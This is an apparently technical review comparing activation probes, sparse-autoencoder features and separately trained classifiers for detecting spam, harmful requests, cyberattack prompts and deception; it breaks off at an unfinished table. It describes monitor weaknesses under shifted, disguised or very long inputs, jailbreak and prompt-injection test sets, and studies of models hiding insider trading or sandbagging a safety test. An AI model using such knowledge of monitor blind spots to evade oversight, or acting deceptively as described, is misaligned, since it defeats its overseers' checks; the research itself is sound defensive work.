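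The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from different collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that did not appear in training. For instance, a prompt might ask for synonyms of a harmful request's key words instead of a word count.

A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single feature fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features fit it well and also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

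They suspected that the autoencoders were the problem, since these had been trained on ordinary text rather than a chatbot's replies. They trained new ones entirely on conversations and also trained the existing ones further. Both approaches worked about equally well, and the improved features closed about half the gap to the probe on raw activations. Adding the harmful and harmless prompts themselves to the autoencoders' training data made no clear difference.

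Features did help the researchers clean the data. One of the features that best separated the classes responded to question marks, which separated them only because all the questions were in the harmless collection. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The cleaning made the comparison less favourable to features, since a probe on raw activations trained on the uncleaned data would probably have learned the same cues and done worse on the shifted test. An operator can use this method even if the model to be probed has no autoencoder, because the flaw is in the texts and features from any suitable model can reveal it.

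The raw probe's score was also nearly perfect, so the test can show that features are worse on this task, but could not have shown that they were much better.

### What an autoencoder loses

There are two possible reasons for the weaker results with 20 features. Either the probe needed more features, or the autoencoder had failed to capture some of the relevant information. To separate these, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. The reconstruction is x̂ = Df + c, so the probe's score is

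w · x̂ + b = f_1 (w · d_1) + f_2 (w · d_2) + … + w · c + b,

where f_i is the value of feature i and d_i is its direction. This is a weighted sum of all the features, so a short list can't be the cause of any loss.

| Autoencoder | Loss on training data | Loss on new data of the same kind | Loss on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

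The table shows that a probe did substantially worse on the reconstruction than on the raw activations when the data was shifted, but the difference was negligible on familiar data. An operator who tested only on familiar data would therefore have concluded that the autoencoder kept everything the probe needed.

The natural reading of this result, and the one Smith and colleagues give, is that autoencoders discard relevant information. But training on the reconstruction may instead have chosen a direction that works less well on new jailbreaks, since many different directions can separate an easy training set perfectly. Applying the original probe's weights to the reconstruction, without retraining, would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, using every feature did not restore the raw probe's performance.

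Nobody has a list of the concepts a real language model uses, so researchers can't directly check whether an autoencoder has missed some. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Logistic regression probes detected the 4,096 most common features with a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The autoencoder failed to recover the features cleanly even though they were known to exist as directions in the activations. Unlike the autoencoder, however, the probes had labels for every feature.

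The same pattern appears with images. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on a network's original representation had an F1 of 0.998 on a small set of photographs, while the best combinations of autoencoder features reached 0.897 with one type of autoencoder and 0.752 with another. According to the paper, the methods did not get equal supervision, so the gap overstates the loss of information.

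The usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces, can hide such losses. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) show that in some models a few enormous values put nearly all of this variation along one direction. If that direction accounts for 99.9% of the variation and the autoencoder reproduces it perfectly, missing a third of the remaining 0.1% adds only about 0.03% to the reported error. Their autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction.

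The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction, train the autoencoder on the rest, and add the direction back afterwards. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% for Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% for the other models. But average classification accuracy with 20 features changed by less than one percentage point for every model across four standard tasks, including film-review sentiment and news topics.

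This is consistent with Google DeepMind's result, because Delisle and Tan did not test shifted data, and the DeepMind researchers also found almost no loss on familiar data. The dominant-direction problem can't explain why features did badly in the earlier comparisons, because the error outside that direction was only 2–5% higher than the reported error for the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope autoencoders.

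Newer autoencoder designs have not clearly solved the problem either. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probe performance, but the trend was not statistically significant.

An operator could also skip the autoencoder and use the model's neurons, the units inside each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP). Unlike the entries of the residual stream, neurons pass through a non-linear function one at a time, so a single neuron can have a meaning of its own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) uses the same 113 tasks to compare neurons with the features of transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate one of the model's operations. As its subtitle puts it, many of these features are "neurons in disguise". If so, some of the features that researchers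 train transcoders to find were already available as neurons in the model.

### Whether a perfect autoencoder would win

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not help. The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts imprecisely or missed some entirely. Or it may represent spurious cues just as well as real ones, so that a short list of features is no more likely to contain real cues than spurious ones. They suspect a mixture of these. Better autoencoders would fix only the imprecise or missing concepts.

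Sam Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected in the discussion of the post that such experiments don't really test autoencoders. He argued that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thinks a fairer test would let a person approve or reject particular features based on their descriptions.

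Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have been content with features that did nearly as well as the raw probe. The size of the gap worried him because it suggested that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. He also said that he had lost confidence because of several disappointing results, not this test alone. The team moved most of its effort to other research.

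Marks is right that the experiment can't settle what features are good for in general. But an operator choosing a classifier doesn't need to know whether the problem is the autoencoder or the idea of using few concepts. The operator can only use existing autoencoders, and on this task they made the classifier worse.

Probes on raw activations can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies. For example, a test might pair concepts 1 and 3 after training has paired only 1 with 2 and 2 with 3. When a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, two different combinations can produce the same activation vector, and no linear probe can classify both correctly if their labels should differ. A better method of extracting concepts could in principle beat a linear probe, but the paper finds that current sparse autoencoders also fail on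 new combinations.

### Questions that have no answer

Whether features or raw activations work better can depend on how the test data differ from the training data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025) studied whether Gemma 2's activations show that a question can't be answered from the information given. They trained a probe on raw activations and found the best single features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. On other SQuAD questions, the raw probe was right about 90% of the time and the best features about 80%.

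They then tested the features and the raw probe on four other kinds of question. On a second collection of passages with questions, a few of the top features did as well as the raw probe. Several features and the raw probe all did well on equations, where the unanswerable problems contained an undefined variable. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions. In the last test, the prompt mentioned a person and asked for their age, which the model could answer correctly only if the person was famous. The raw probe did badly on this test, while a few features did fairly well.

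Neither method was consistently better. These results are for layer 31, and both methods generally did worse at layer 20. They also did much worse when the researchers trained them on the yes-or-no questions instead of SQuAD. The unanswerable yes-or-no questions were made by pairing a passage with a question from a similar passage, so they covered only one way a question can lack an answer.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched with labels from the new tests, they found features that worked well on the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, even at layer 20. The search on SQuAD had selected different features. Combining several of those SQuAD features improved results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other tests.

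This result is more encouraging for features than Google DeepMind's, since the right information was present and only the search for it had failed. But it's of limited use to an operator, because finding those features required labels from the new kind of question, and an operator with those labels could also use them to retrain the raw probe.

### Why the studies disagree

Anthropic, Gallifant and colleagues, OpenAI and Goodfire all reported some advantage for features. The explanation with the best experimental support is that some of the raw probes were too weak. When Kantamneni and colleagues added learned attention to the raw probe and allowed both kinds of probe to use either pooling or the last token, the features' share of wins fell from 19.6% to 8.7%. Anthropic pooled raw activations by taking the maximum of each entry, which is unsuitable for them. Gallifant and colleagues compared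 pooled features with raw activations from the last token, as did OpenAI in its main comparison. Stronger raw probes might have reduced or removed the advantage in all three studies.

This remains a guess about those particular results. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that Kantamneni and Gallifant both tested pooled features, so pooling alone can't explain why they disagree. The studies also differ in their data, how they chose features, and their classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues tried Gallifant's method of turning each feature into a 1 or a 0, and it made results worse. But they applied it to each feature's maximum instead of its total, and kept 128 features instead of all of them, so they didn't repeat it exactly.

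The text used to train the autoencoder also matters. Google DeepMind closed about half the gap between features and raw activations by training its autoencoder on chat, though the features still did worse. Anthropic's features improved on most tests when its autoencoder was trained on more biology text. This could help explain why organisations that train an autoencoder for their own purposes report better results than researchers who download a general one.

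Weak baselines can't explain Goodfire's result for Rakuten, because the features also beat probes with learned attention trained on raw activations. Goodfire suggested several other explanations, some of which have more evidence than others.

Goodfire's developers suspected that their relatively small autoencoder had helped. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this across their tasks and found that smaller autoencoders did only negligibly better. Their smallest had about 16,000 features for vectors of 3,584 entries, which is fewer than five features per entry, compared with eight in Goodfire's. It still did not beat raw activations, so size is unlikely to be the main reason for Goodfire's result.

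Studies disagree about whether features help when some training labels are wrong. Goodfire deliberately added errors to its training data and found that feature-based probes generally did better than probes on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues also added errors but found that features didn't help on average. Both experiments isolated the effect of wrong labels, so some other difference in their designs must explain the disagreement. It may be the type of error, since Goodfire gave personal data the wrong category, such as calling a name an address, while Kantamneni and colleagues reversed yes-or-no labels. Researchers' conclusions have also changed with the baselines they compared features against. According to Heindrich and colleagues, four of the five researchers on the Kantamneni paper had reported in 2024 that features helped with corrupted labels and very small datasets.

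The evidence conflicts on whether features handle different languages better than raw activations do. Features did better on Anthropic's translated prompts but worse on OpenAI's naturally multilingual texts. They also often did worse in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests on data that differed from the training data, three of which changed the language. Goodfire's Japanese and English results came from different models and autoencoders, so they can't settle the question. A clean test would use one model, one autoencoder and the same messages in both languages.

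The answerability results suggest that the kind of shift between training and test data matters more than its size. Rakuten's real messages differed a lot from its synthetic training data, but Google DeepMind's test also had a large shift, with new sources and new jailbreaks, and the raw probe's performance barely dropped. None of these studies increased the shift step by step while keeping everything else the same.

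Rakuten's system had to classify each token, whereas the comparisons that favoured raw activations classified whole texts. A feature that fires on surnames may be particularly well suited to classifying tokens, since autoencoders learn from one token's activations at a time. This is plausible, but none of these studies compared token labels with whole-text labels on the same data. Goodfire could do so fairly easily by also classifying each message by whether it contains any personal data.

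## Comparison with separately trained classifiers

Comparing raw activations with features leaves out the separate fine-tuned or prompted model that most companies would otherwise use. Rakuten's fine-tuned DeBERTa equalled or beat the feature-based probe, which suggests that a separate model is worth serious consideration.

### What a separate model offers

A linear probe can only reweight what the main model has already computed. Fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so the model can learn to compute something new. For example, a company might count a newsletter as spam only if it has no unsubscribe link. A general language model probably won't track whether a link is missing while it summarises an email, but fine-tuning can train a model to do so.

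A separate classifier also needs no access to another model's internals. Many companies use a language model through an API that returns only text, so they have no activations to probe. They could run a second model alongside it and probe that one, but they would then be paying for a second model, as they would with a separate classifier.

It can take in information that the main model never reads, too. Zeynalov and Mammadli (2026), in *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models*, describe a filter for outgoing text messages that uses the time since the sender's previous message. The same words may be harmless in one message and suspicious in a burst of hundreds. (They have not yet measured how much the timing helps.)

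Another advantage of a separate classifier that reads incoming mail is that changing the language model doesn't change the classifier's answers, whereas it may change a probe's. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related tasks on two small models, changed the models in twelve ways, and tested the original probes on the changed models. Storing a model's weights less precisely did the probes little harm, but fine-tuning the model lowered the AUC of 43–54% of them by at least 0.05, depending on the fine-tuning method. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, and probes for whether the model would refuse a request were the least fragile.

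This is less serious than it sounds, because the information was usually still in the activations and had only moved. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 of the damaged cases that needed it by realigning the activations, without any new labels. But the operator has to know that the probe needs repair. An operator who switches to an unrelated model has to train a new probe, because the old weights won't work on it.

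### Spam filters that read only the text

For plain text tasks, a separate classifier can be very small. Two studies from overlapping teams used the same collection of about 67,000 text messages from 2012 onwards, and each tested on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ordinary messages. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained conventional classifiers in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, while Salman and Basta (2025) used large language models in *SpaLLM-Guard*.

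| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a support vector machine | 95.2% | 90.5% | 0.3% |
| fastText | 98.5% | 97.3% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0.3% |
| Prompted Llama 2 70B, no examples | 72.1% | 98.4% | 52.6% |
| Prompted GPT-4, no examples | 92.8% | 85.7% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned Mixtral | 98.6% | above 98% | below 2% |

A support vector machine fits a linear rule, and fastText learns a vector for each word and averages the vectors. BERT, an early language model that processes text but does not generate it, performed slightly better than Mixtral despite being far smaller. The word-count classifier had a lower false positive rate than most of the probes in this report, but it missed about one in ten spam messages.

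Prompting did worse than training. A few labelled examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy to 97.2%, and asking it to reason step by step raised it to 97.6%, still below fastText. *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT for Spam Email Detection* (2024) also found that ChatGPT did worse than trained models, except on a Chinese dataset with little training data, where it had some advantage. These language models are old, and current ones would probably do better. The main advantage of prompting is that an operator can change the definition of spam by editing a sentence.

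In *Spam Detection Using BERT* (2022), a fine-tuned BERT caught 833 of 846 spam emails from the Enron collection and wrongly flagged 10 of 822 ordinary ones. *ExplainableDetector* (2024) reports that a support vector machine was 97.85% accurate at detecting spam text messages, while RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, was 99.37% accurate. With equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages, the gap between them shrank to a quarter of a percentage point.

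These figures are not directly comparable with those from the spam probes. The BERT study trained on about 15,000 Enron emails and tested on others from the same collection. Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes were trained on at most 150 real spam emails and were also tested on text messages, which made the task harder. However, it was made easier by the absence of any messages that the language model itself misclassified. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not train a separate text classifier for comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues' raw-activation probe had an AUC of 0.999 on spam texts, so probes also do very well when training and test messages are alike. Nearly every method works at that level, so the choice between them should depend on something other than classification performance.

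Random splits also inflate the scores of all these classifiers, because near-copies of one spam message can land in both the training and the test data. When Salman and colleagues ran other people's published spam models on their own test messages, the seven best caught only 68–91% of the spam. Their own BERT caught 910 of 913 scam texts from a separate collection, but most of those texts resembled spam it had trained on. The collection also had no ordinary messages, so this test doesn't measure false positives. I think the two results suggest that what the training data covers matters a great deal, but the published models' training data is unknown.

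Real traffic can be much harder to classify. Zeynalov and Mammadli used 43,741 messages that a business platform sent in late 2025, and counted a message as spam if the phone carrier had flagged it. Even with a random split, a classifier based on word counts had an AUC of 0.872 and a fine-tuned DeBERTa had 0.901. Their deployed filter, tested on other messages, caught 91% of the spam but also flagged 27% of the messages that the carrier had delivered. Carriers also judge senders by their reputation and behaviour, so neither these classifiers nor a probe could fully predict carriers' decisions from the text alone.

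### Probes and language models on the same task

McKenzie and colleagues directly compared probes with separately trained classifiers, which the spam studies did not do. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, and fine-tuned four separate models, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights, on the same synthetic messages. They also prompted six models of up to 70 billion weights. Because models often refused to discuss the test conversations, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to two ready-made answers, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, instead of letting it write its own.

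The six test datasets had 6,461 examples in all. They included conversations about harming others, requests to use software tools, medical notes, doctor-patient dialogues, mental health posts, and attempts in several languages to get harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled the examples, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones and balanced the classes. GPT-4o had also written and labelled the training messages, so a classifier could do well by learning which messages GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

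On mean AUC, the probes were about level with fine-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion weights. More exactly, they beat the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B and all the 1-billion-weight models, while the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B tended to do better than they did. The paper gives these figures for probes and prompts on the same models:

| Model | Probe on its activations | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.877 |
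| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.916 | 0.929 |

(Another of the paper's tables gives higher figures for the prompted models, including 0.970 for the 70B one, so the probes may have been further behind.)

The win over Gemma 3 12B is weak evidence because the model's results varied between training runs, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that they had not found good settings for it. For technical reasons, they did not fine-tune the 27B and 70B models, so the comparison lacks the strongest possible separate classifier.

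The gap was clearer at low false positive rates. When 1% of low-stakes conversations were wrongly flagged, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Even the prompted Llama 3.1 8B, which had a lower AUC than the probe, did better at this setting, so choosing between the two by AUC alone would have meant picking the worse one. Neither the probe nor the best language model caught enough to be used as a filter that blocks users by itself, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes to choose cases for a closer look.

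The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On the multilingual attempts to get harmful answers, the probes beat everything except the prompted Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose activations they used. The researchers think the labels there were ambiguous and that different models judged borderline cases differently. On the mental health posts, the probes did worse than almost every other classifier, for unknown reasons.

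Some of the probe's mistakes resemble those of a classifier that only counts words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but its rating changed when the researchers deleted "emergency". It also misclassified prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering". The researchers wrote these examples to find the probe's weaknesses and did not report how the language models performed on them.

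Further training on as few as 32 examples from real use significantly improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. This is a strong practical advantage, since most operators can label 32 conversations in an afternoon. But the fine-tuned models did not get the same examples, so it is unclear whether they would have improved as much. The prompted models did not get them either, although including a few examples in the prompt considerably improved GPT-4's spam classification. When the researchers varied the number of synthetic training messages, the probes needed fewer than Llama 3.1 8B and about as many as Llama 3.2 1B.

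The AUC of prompted classifiers depended on the wording of the question, especially for small models. Asking the models to reason first raised Gemma 3 12B's AUC from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.970 to 0.928. The smallest Llama model failed to give a valid answer 77% of the time when asked to reason. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini also compares probes with prompted models, mainly on inputs unlike the training data.

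### Anthropic's comparison by size

Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family to detect prompts about biological weapons, to test how large a separate classifier has to be to match a probe. Running these models takes about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as running the main model. The probes and the partly retrained copies of the main model used the same 70,000 training prompts.

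They tried three kinds of probe. The first averages the activations over the prompt. The second also trains on averages, but in use it scores each token separately and keeps a moving average,

m_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × m_(t−1),

where s_t is the score of token t. The prompt's score is the highest value that m_t reaches. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens that all score 0.1, except for two in a row that score 0.9 and 0.8. The plain average of the scores is still about 0.1. The moving average rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.65, so the prompt stands out. The third probe adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and reads the last token, much like OpenAI's prompted probing.

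| Method | Illustrative cost, as a share of the main model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% model |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with the 25% model |

The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are rough estimates because Anthropic keeps the actual figures confidential. The researchers describe the better probes as comparable to the 2% model, so a probe that uses almost no compute can replace a small classifier but not a large one. The pooling rule mattered more than one might expect, since the plain mean performed worse than a model that uses well under 1% of the main model's compute.

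The more impressive result came from retraining a copy of only the last layer. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over this. All of these versions performed slightly worse than a fully retrained copy of the main model.

The test was demanding in some ways. About 4,000 of the harmful prompts were dangerous questions from a fixed set, disguised partly by methods that were not in the training data. Another 2,500 came from people who had got past Anthropic's safeguards and obtained harmful answers. Many of the harmless prompts sounded dangerous, so false positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. However, the attackers were working against other classifiers and could not adapt to these. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that the smaller models might have done better with longer general training.

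### Why a larger model's representations may carry over better

At the end of training, the partly retrained models made similar errors to much smaller models on data like their training set, but did far better than the smaller models on the new prompts. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that being based on a larger model helped the partly retrained models generalise.

This is probably because the classifiers get their knowledge from different sources. A large model has been trained on enough text to represent a request in roughly the same way whether it comes in English, in Korean or inside a story. A layer trained on top of it only has to learn which requests are dangerous. A small model has to learn more of this from the 70,000 synthetic prompts, and it may instead learn quirks of how those prompts are written, which help only on similar data.

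The advantage seems to come from the large model's size rather than from the small number of weights trained, though training fewer weights does leave less room to fit the quirks. The large model did slightly better still when it was completely retrained, and the number of retrained layers made no clear difference. McKenzie and colleagues' results fit this explanation only loosely. Their probes' mean AUC rose from 0.887 on an 8B model to 0.913 on a 27B one, but only to 0.916 on a 70B one. Two of these models are Llamas and one is a Gemma, so size is not the only difference between them.

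### Probes that read every token and layer

Most of the probes described so far read one layer. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (January 2026), Meyoyan and Del Corro tested probes that read all the layers, so nobody has to choose one in advance. Their method combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines the layers' vectors into a single vector for a linear classifier.

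The probe combines the vectors in one of three ways. The simplest takes the mean or maximum of each entry across the vectors. The second, *scoring attention*, weights the tokens and layers much as learned attention does, but first uses the function tanh to limit every score to between −1 and 1, so no token can count more than about seven times as much as another. The third, *multi-head attention*, mixes information between the vectors before pooling them, as a transformer's own layers do.

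The main tests used Llama 3.2 3B and two safety datasets. ToxicChat contains real users' prompts to a chatbot, and WildGuardMix is a larger mixture that includes synthetic prompts. The table shows F1 scores. The last column gives scores for probes trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat.

| Classifier | Trained weights | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix to ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
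| Simple pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Scoring attention | 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |
| ToxicChat-T5, a separate model | 780 million | 82.2 | – | – |
| WildGuard, a separate model | 7 billion | – | 88.9 | 70.8 |

The best probe was therefore about as good as separate models many times its size. It also got similar results on ToxicChat with two larger language models, scoring 86.2 and 83.8. On film reviews its accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 95.3% for a large fine-tuned DeBERTa, and on a task with several emotion categories both scored 87.7%. The trained probes were much more accurate than Llama 3.2 3B's own answers when asked directly, which were right only 77.6% of the time on the reviews and 44.6% on the emotions.

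There are reasons to discount this a little. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations of their probes for each dataset, while most of the figures for separate models come from other papers. Also, a probe with 35 million weights is no longer a small linear rule, and the DeBERTa that Zeynalov and Mammadli fine-tuned has only 86 million in its main part. The scoring-attention probe is closer to what people usually mean by a probe, and it did worse than both separate models in every comparison in the table.

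The smallest training set in these experiments had 7,000 examples, so it is unclear whether the larger probe would work with a few hundred. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that probes may fail silently on new kinds of harm, while a full language model can reason about unfamiliar kinds of text. They think safety systems that face fast-changing threats may still need a dedicated model despite its cost.

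### Properties that the text may not show

A careful reader could judge all the properties discussed so far from the text. Supporters of probes argue that the text doesn't reveal some other properties. If a model gives a wrong date, a reader with an encyclopedia can tell that the date is wrong, but not whether the model had internally represented the correct one. The model's activations might contain that information.

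Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes for detecting dishonest answers. They used MASK, a set of questions that a model answers first under neutral conditions and then under pressure, for example from a user whose boss insists on the wrong year. They kept only questions that Llama 3.3 70B had first answered correctly, so a wrong answer under pressure was probably not due to ignorance. When the probes had ten or fewer dishonest answers to train on, adding 340 honest ones raised the AUC of the five best types of probe by 0.055 on average. They did not compare the probes with a reader of the text.

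Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues made that comparison in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using either pairs of instructions to be honest and deceptive or short role-played scenes. They tested the probes in more realistic situations, in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a cutoff that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the main probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies.

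These are excellent figures, but they don't show that the probe detected anything that wasn't visible in the transcripts. GPT-4o did about as well by reading the transcripts and judging whether Llama had been deceptive, even though the researchers had put more effort into improving the probe. So the deception in these tests was largely visible in the text. The probe could still be detecting something hidden and making other mistakes that cancel out the advantage, but the result gives no particular reason to think so.

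The 1% figure also depends on easy negatives, because ordinary chat has nothing to do with deception. The probe fired on some honest replies about deception, such as confessions of earlier deception, so it may partly be detecting the topic. Other false alarms had no obvious explanation. The researchers consider the probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) tested the idea more directly. In one task, a user hinted at an answer before a model judged whether the writer of an anecdote had behaved badly. The classifier had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's judgment. The researchers turned off written reasoning, so the model replied with a single word, which provided little evidence of this. The classifier was a set of small additions to the model's weights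 that became active only after the reply, so it could read the model's internal state from the conversation without affecting it.

One study compared classifiers that read a model's original activations with classifiers that read activations from rerunning the model on an altered version of the conversation. The alterations either paraphrased the conversation or kept its words but placed all of it inside one message or after a new instruction. For Qwen3 14B, the AUC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with each of the two reruns that kept the words, and 0.88 with the paraphrase. Across all the models and tasks, the original activations were consistently better than the best rerun, but by at most 0.014.

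So most of what predicted the model's behaviour was available without the activations that produced it. This counts against the strongest version of the reply. But the reruns used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show that an unrelated classifier could do as well from the words alone. The original activations also helped noticeably more on conversations where a paraphrase would have changed what the model did. In those cases the behaviour depended on details of the particular run, so one would expect reading the activations to be most useful there.

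## Reliability when the inputs change

Training a probe finds the direction that best separates the two sets of training examples, whether or not it represents the intended concept. Suppose the spam examples are short and the ordinary ones are long office emails with signatures. A probe can score almost perfectly by detecting length or signatures. Test messages from the same two collections differ in the same way, so testing on them can't reveal the problem, and the operator finds out when the filter starts blocking short notes between colleagues. The academic-formatting cue in Anthropic's data was a problem of this kind.

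### Probes that recognise the collection

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. Each probe was trained on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions. On new examples from the same collections, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate. On two other collections of harmful requests, they detected between 0% and 43% of the requests. One possible reason is that the harmful training examples were mostly questions, while the harmless examples and the harmful requests in the other two collections were mostly commands.

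To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three of the models flagged 63–92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they flagged at most 17%. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. On the original data, a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences was usually more than 95% accurate.

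A probe trained on just two collections is close to a worst case. *When Benchmarks Lie* uses 18 collections with 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, ordinary emails, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. It trains a probe on all the collections except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each collection. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections and 0.912 when they didn't. On three other models, the gap was between 8 and 16.5 points. (Some of the gap may come from combining the scores of separately trained probes, which needn't be on the same scale.)

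Accuracy on Enron emails was 99.2% when the training data included other Enron emails and 82.6% when it didn't. All the Enron emails were harmless, so every error was a false alarm. An operator relying on the first figure would expect fewer than one false alarm per hundred emails but could get about seventeen.

The activations make such shortcuts easy to learn. A linear classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from 89% of the time. Removing the directions that identify the collection made results on unseen collections 1.75 points worse, presumably because some of those directions also carry information about harm. None of the seven remedies tested improved results by more than 0.7 points. Sparse autoencoder features didn't reliably help either, doing worse than raw activations on Llama 3.1 8B but better on Gemma 3 27B.

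Separately trained classifiers were also unreliable on these prompts. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that each of the four classifiers flagged. The probe was not trained on the collection used to test it.

| Classifier | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 59.5 | 53.1 | 3.7 |
| LlamaGuard | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 3.0 |
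| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 0.4 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 4.4 |

LlamaGuard is excellent at detecting the plain harmful requests it was built for and poor at detecting the rest. Of two DeBERTa models already fine-tuned to detect prompt injections, one caught only 8% of hidden instructions and the other flagged 82% of harmless prompts. But nobody fine-tuned a separate model on the same datasets as the probe, so the comparison can't show which method generalises better from the same data.

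### Attacks buried in long texts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 examples, none of them long. It then tested the probes on nine kinds of text, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Kinds of text | Weight of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Short coding requests; the same kind of request with whole code repositories added | 50 |
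| Harmless security questions | Single questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked; conversations | 2 |
| Attacks | Short; very long; spread over a conversation; disguised with known jailbreaks; rewritten as stories | 5 |

The long ordinary requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request before, after or among the repositories. They combined the nine error rates e_i into one figure with the weights w_i:

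weighted error = (the sum of w_i × e_i) / (the sum of w_i).

False alarms on ordinary traffic count most because real attacks are very rare. The researchers also used this formula to choose each probe's cutoff, on separate data containing only short texts.

Averaging token scores fails badly on long texts. One earlier attempt to fix this was Anthropic's moving average, which gives each new token half the weight and takes the highest value reached. Google DeepMind's *sliding window* instead looks at ten tokens at a time. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation vector into y_j. For the window that ends at token t, the probe computes

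r_t = (the sum of e^(q · y_j) × (v · y_j)) / (the sum of e^(q · y_j)),

where both sums run over the ten tokens j in the window, and takes the highest r_t. This is learned attention applied to one short stretch at a time. A third rule, which the researchers call MultiMax, gives each of H heads its own direction v_h and adds up their highest values:

score = max_j (v_1 · y_j) + max_j (v_2 · y_j) + … + max_j (v_H · y_j).

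An invented example shows how these rules differ. Harmless tokens score −1, except for a single odd token in one harmless text, which scores 9. An attack consists of 20 tokens in a row that each score 4. The window takes a plain average, and the probe flags any text that scores above 1.

| Text | Mean | Maximum | Moving average | Window of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
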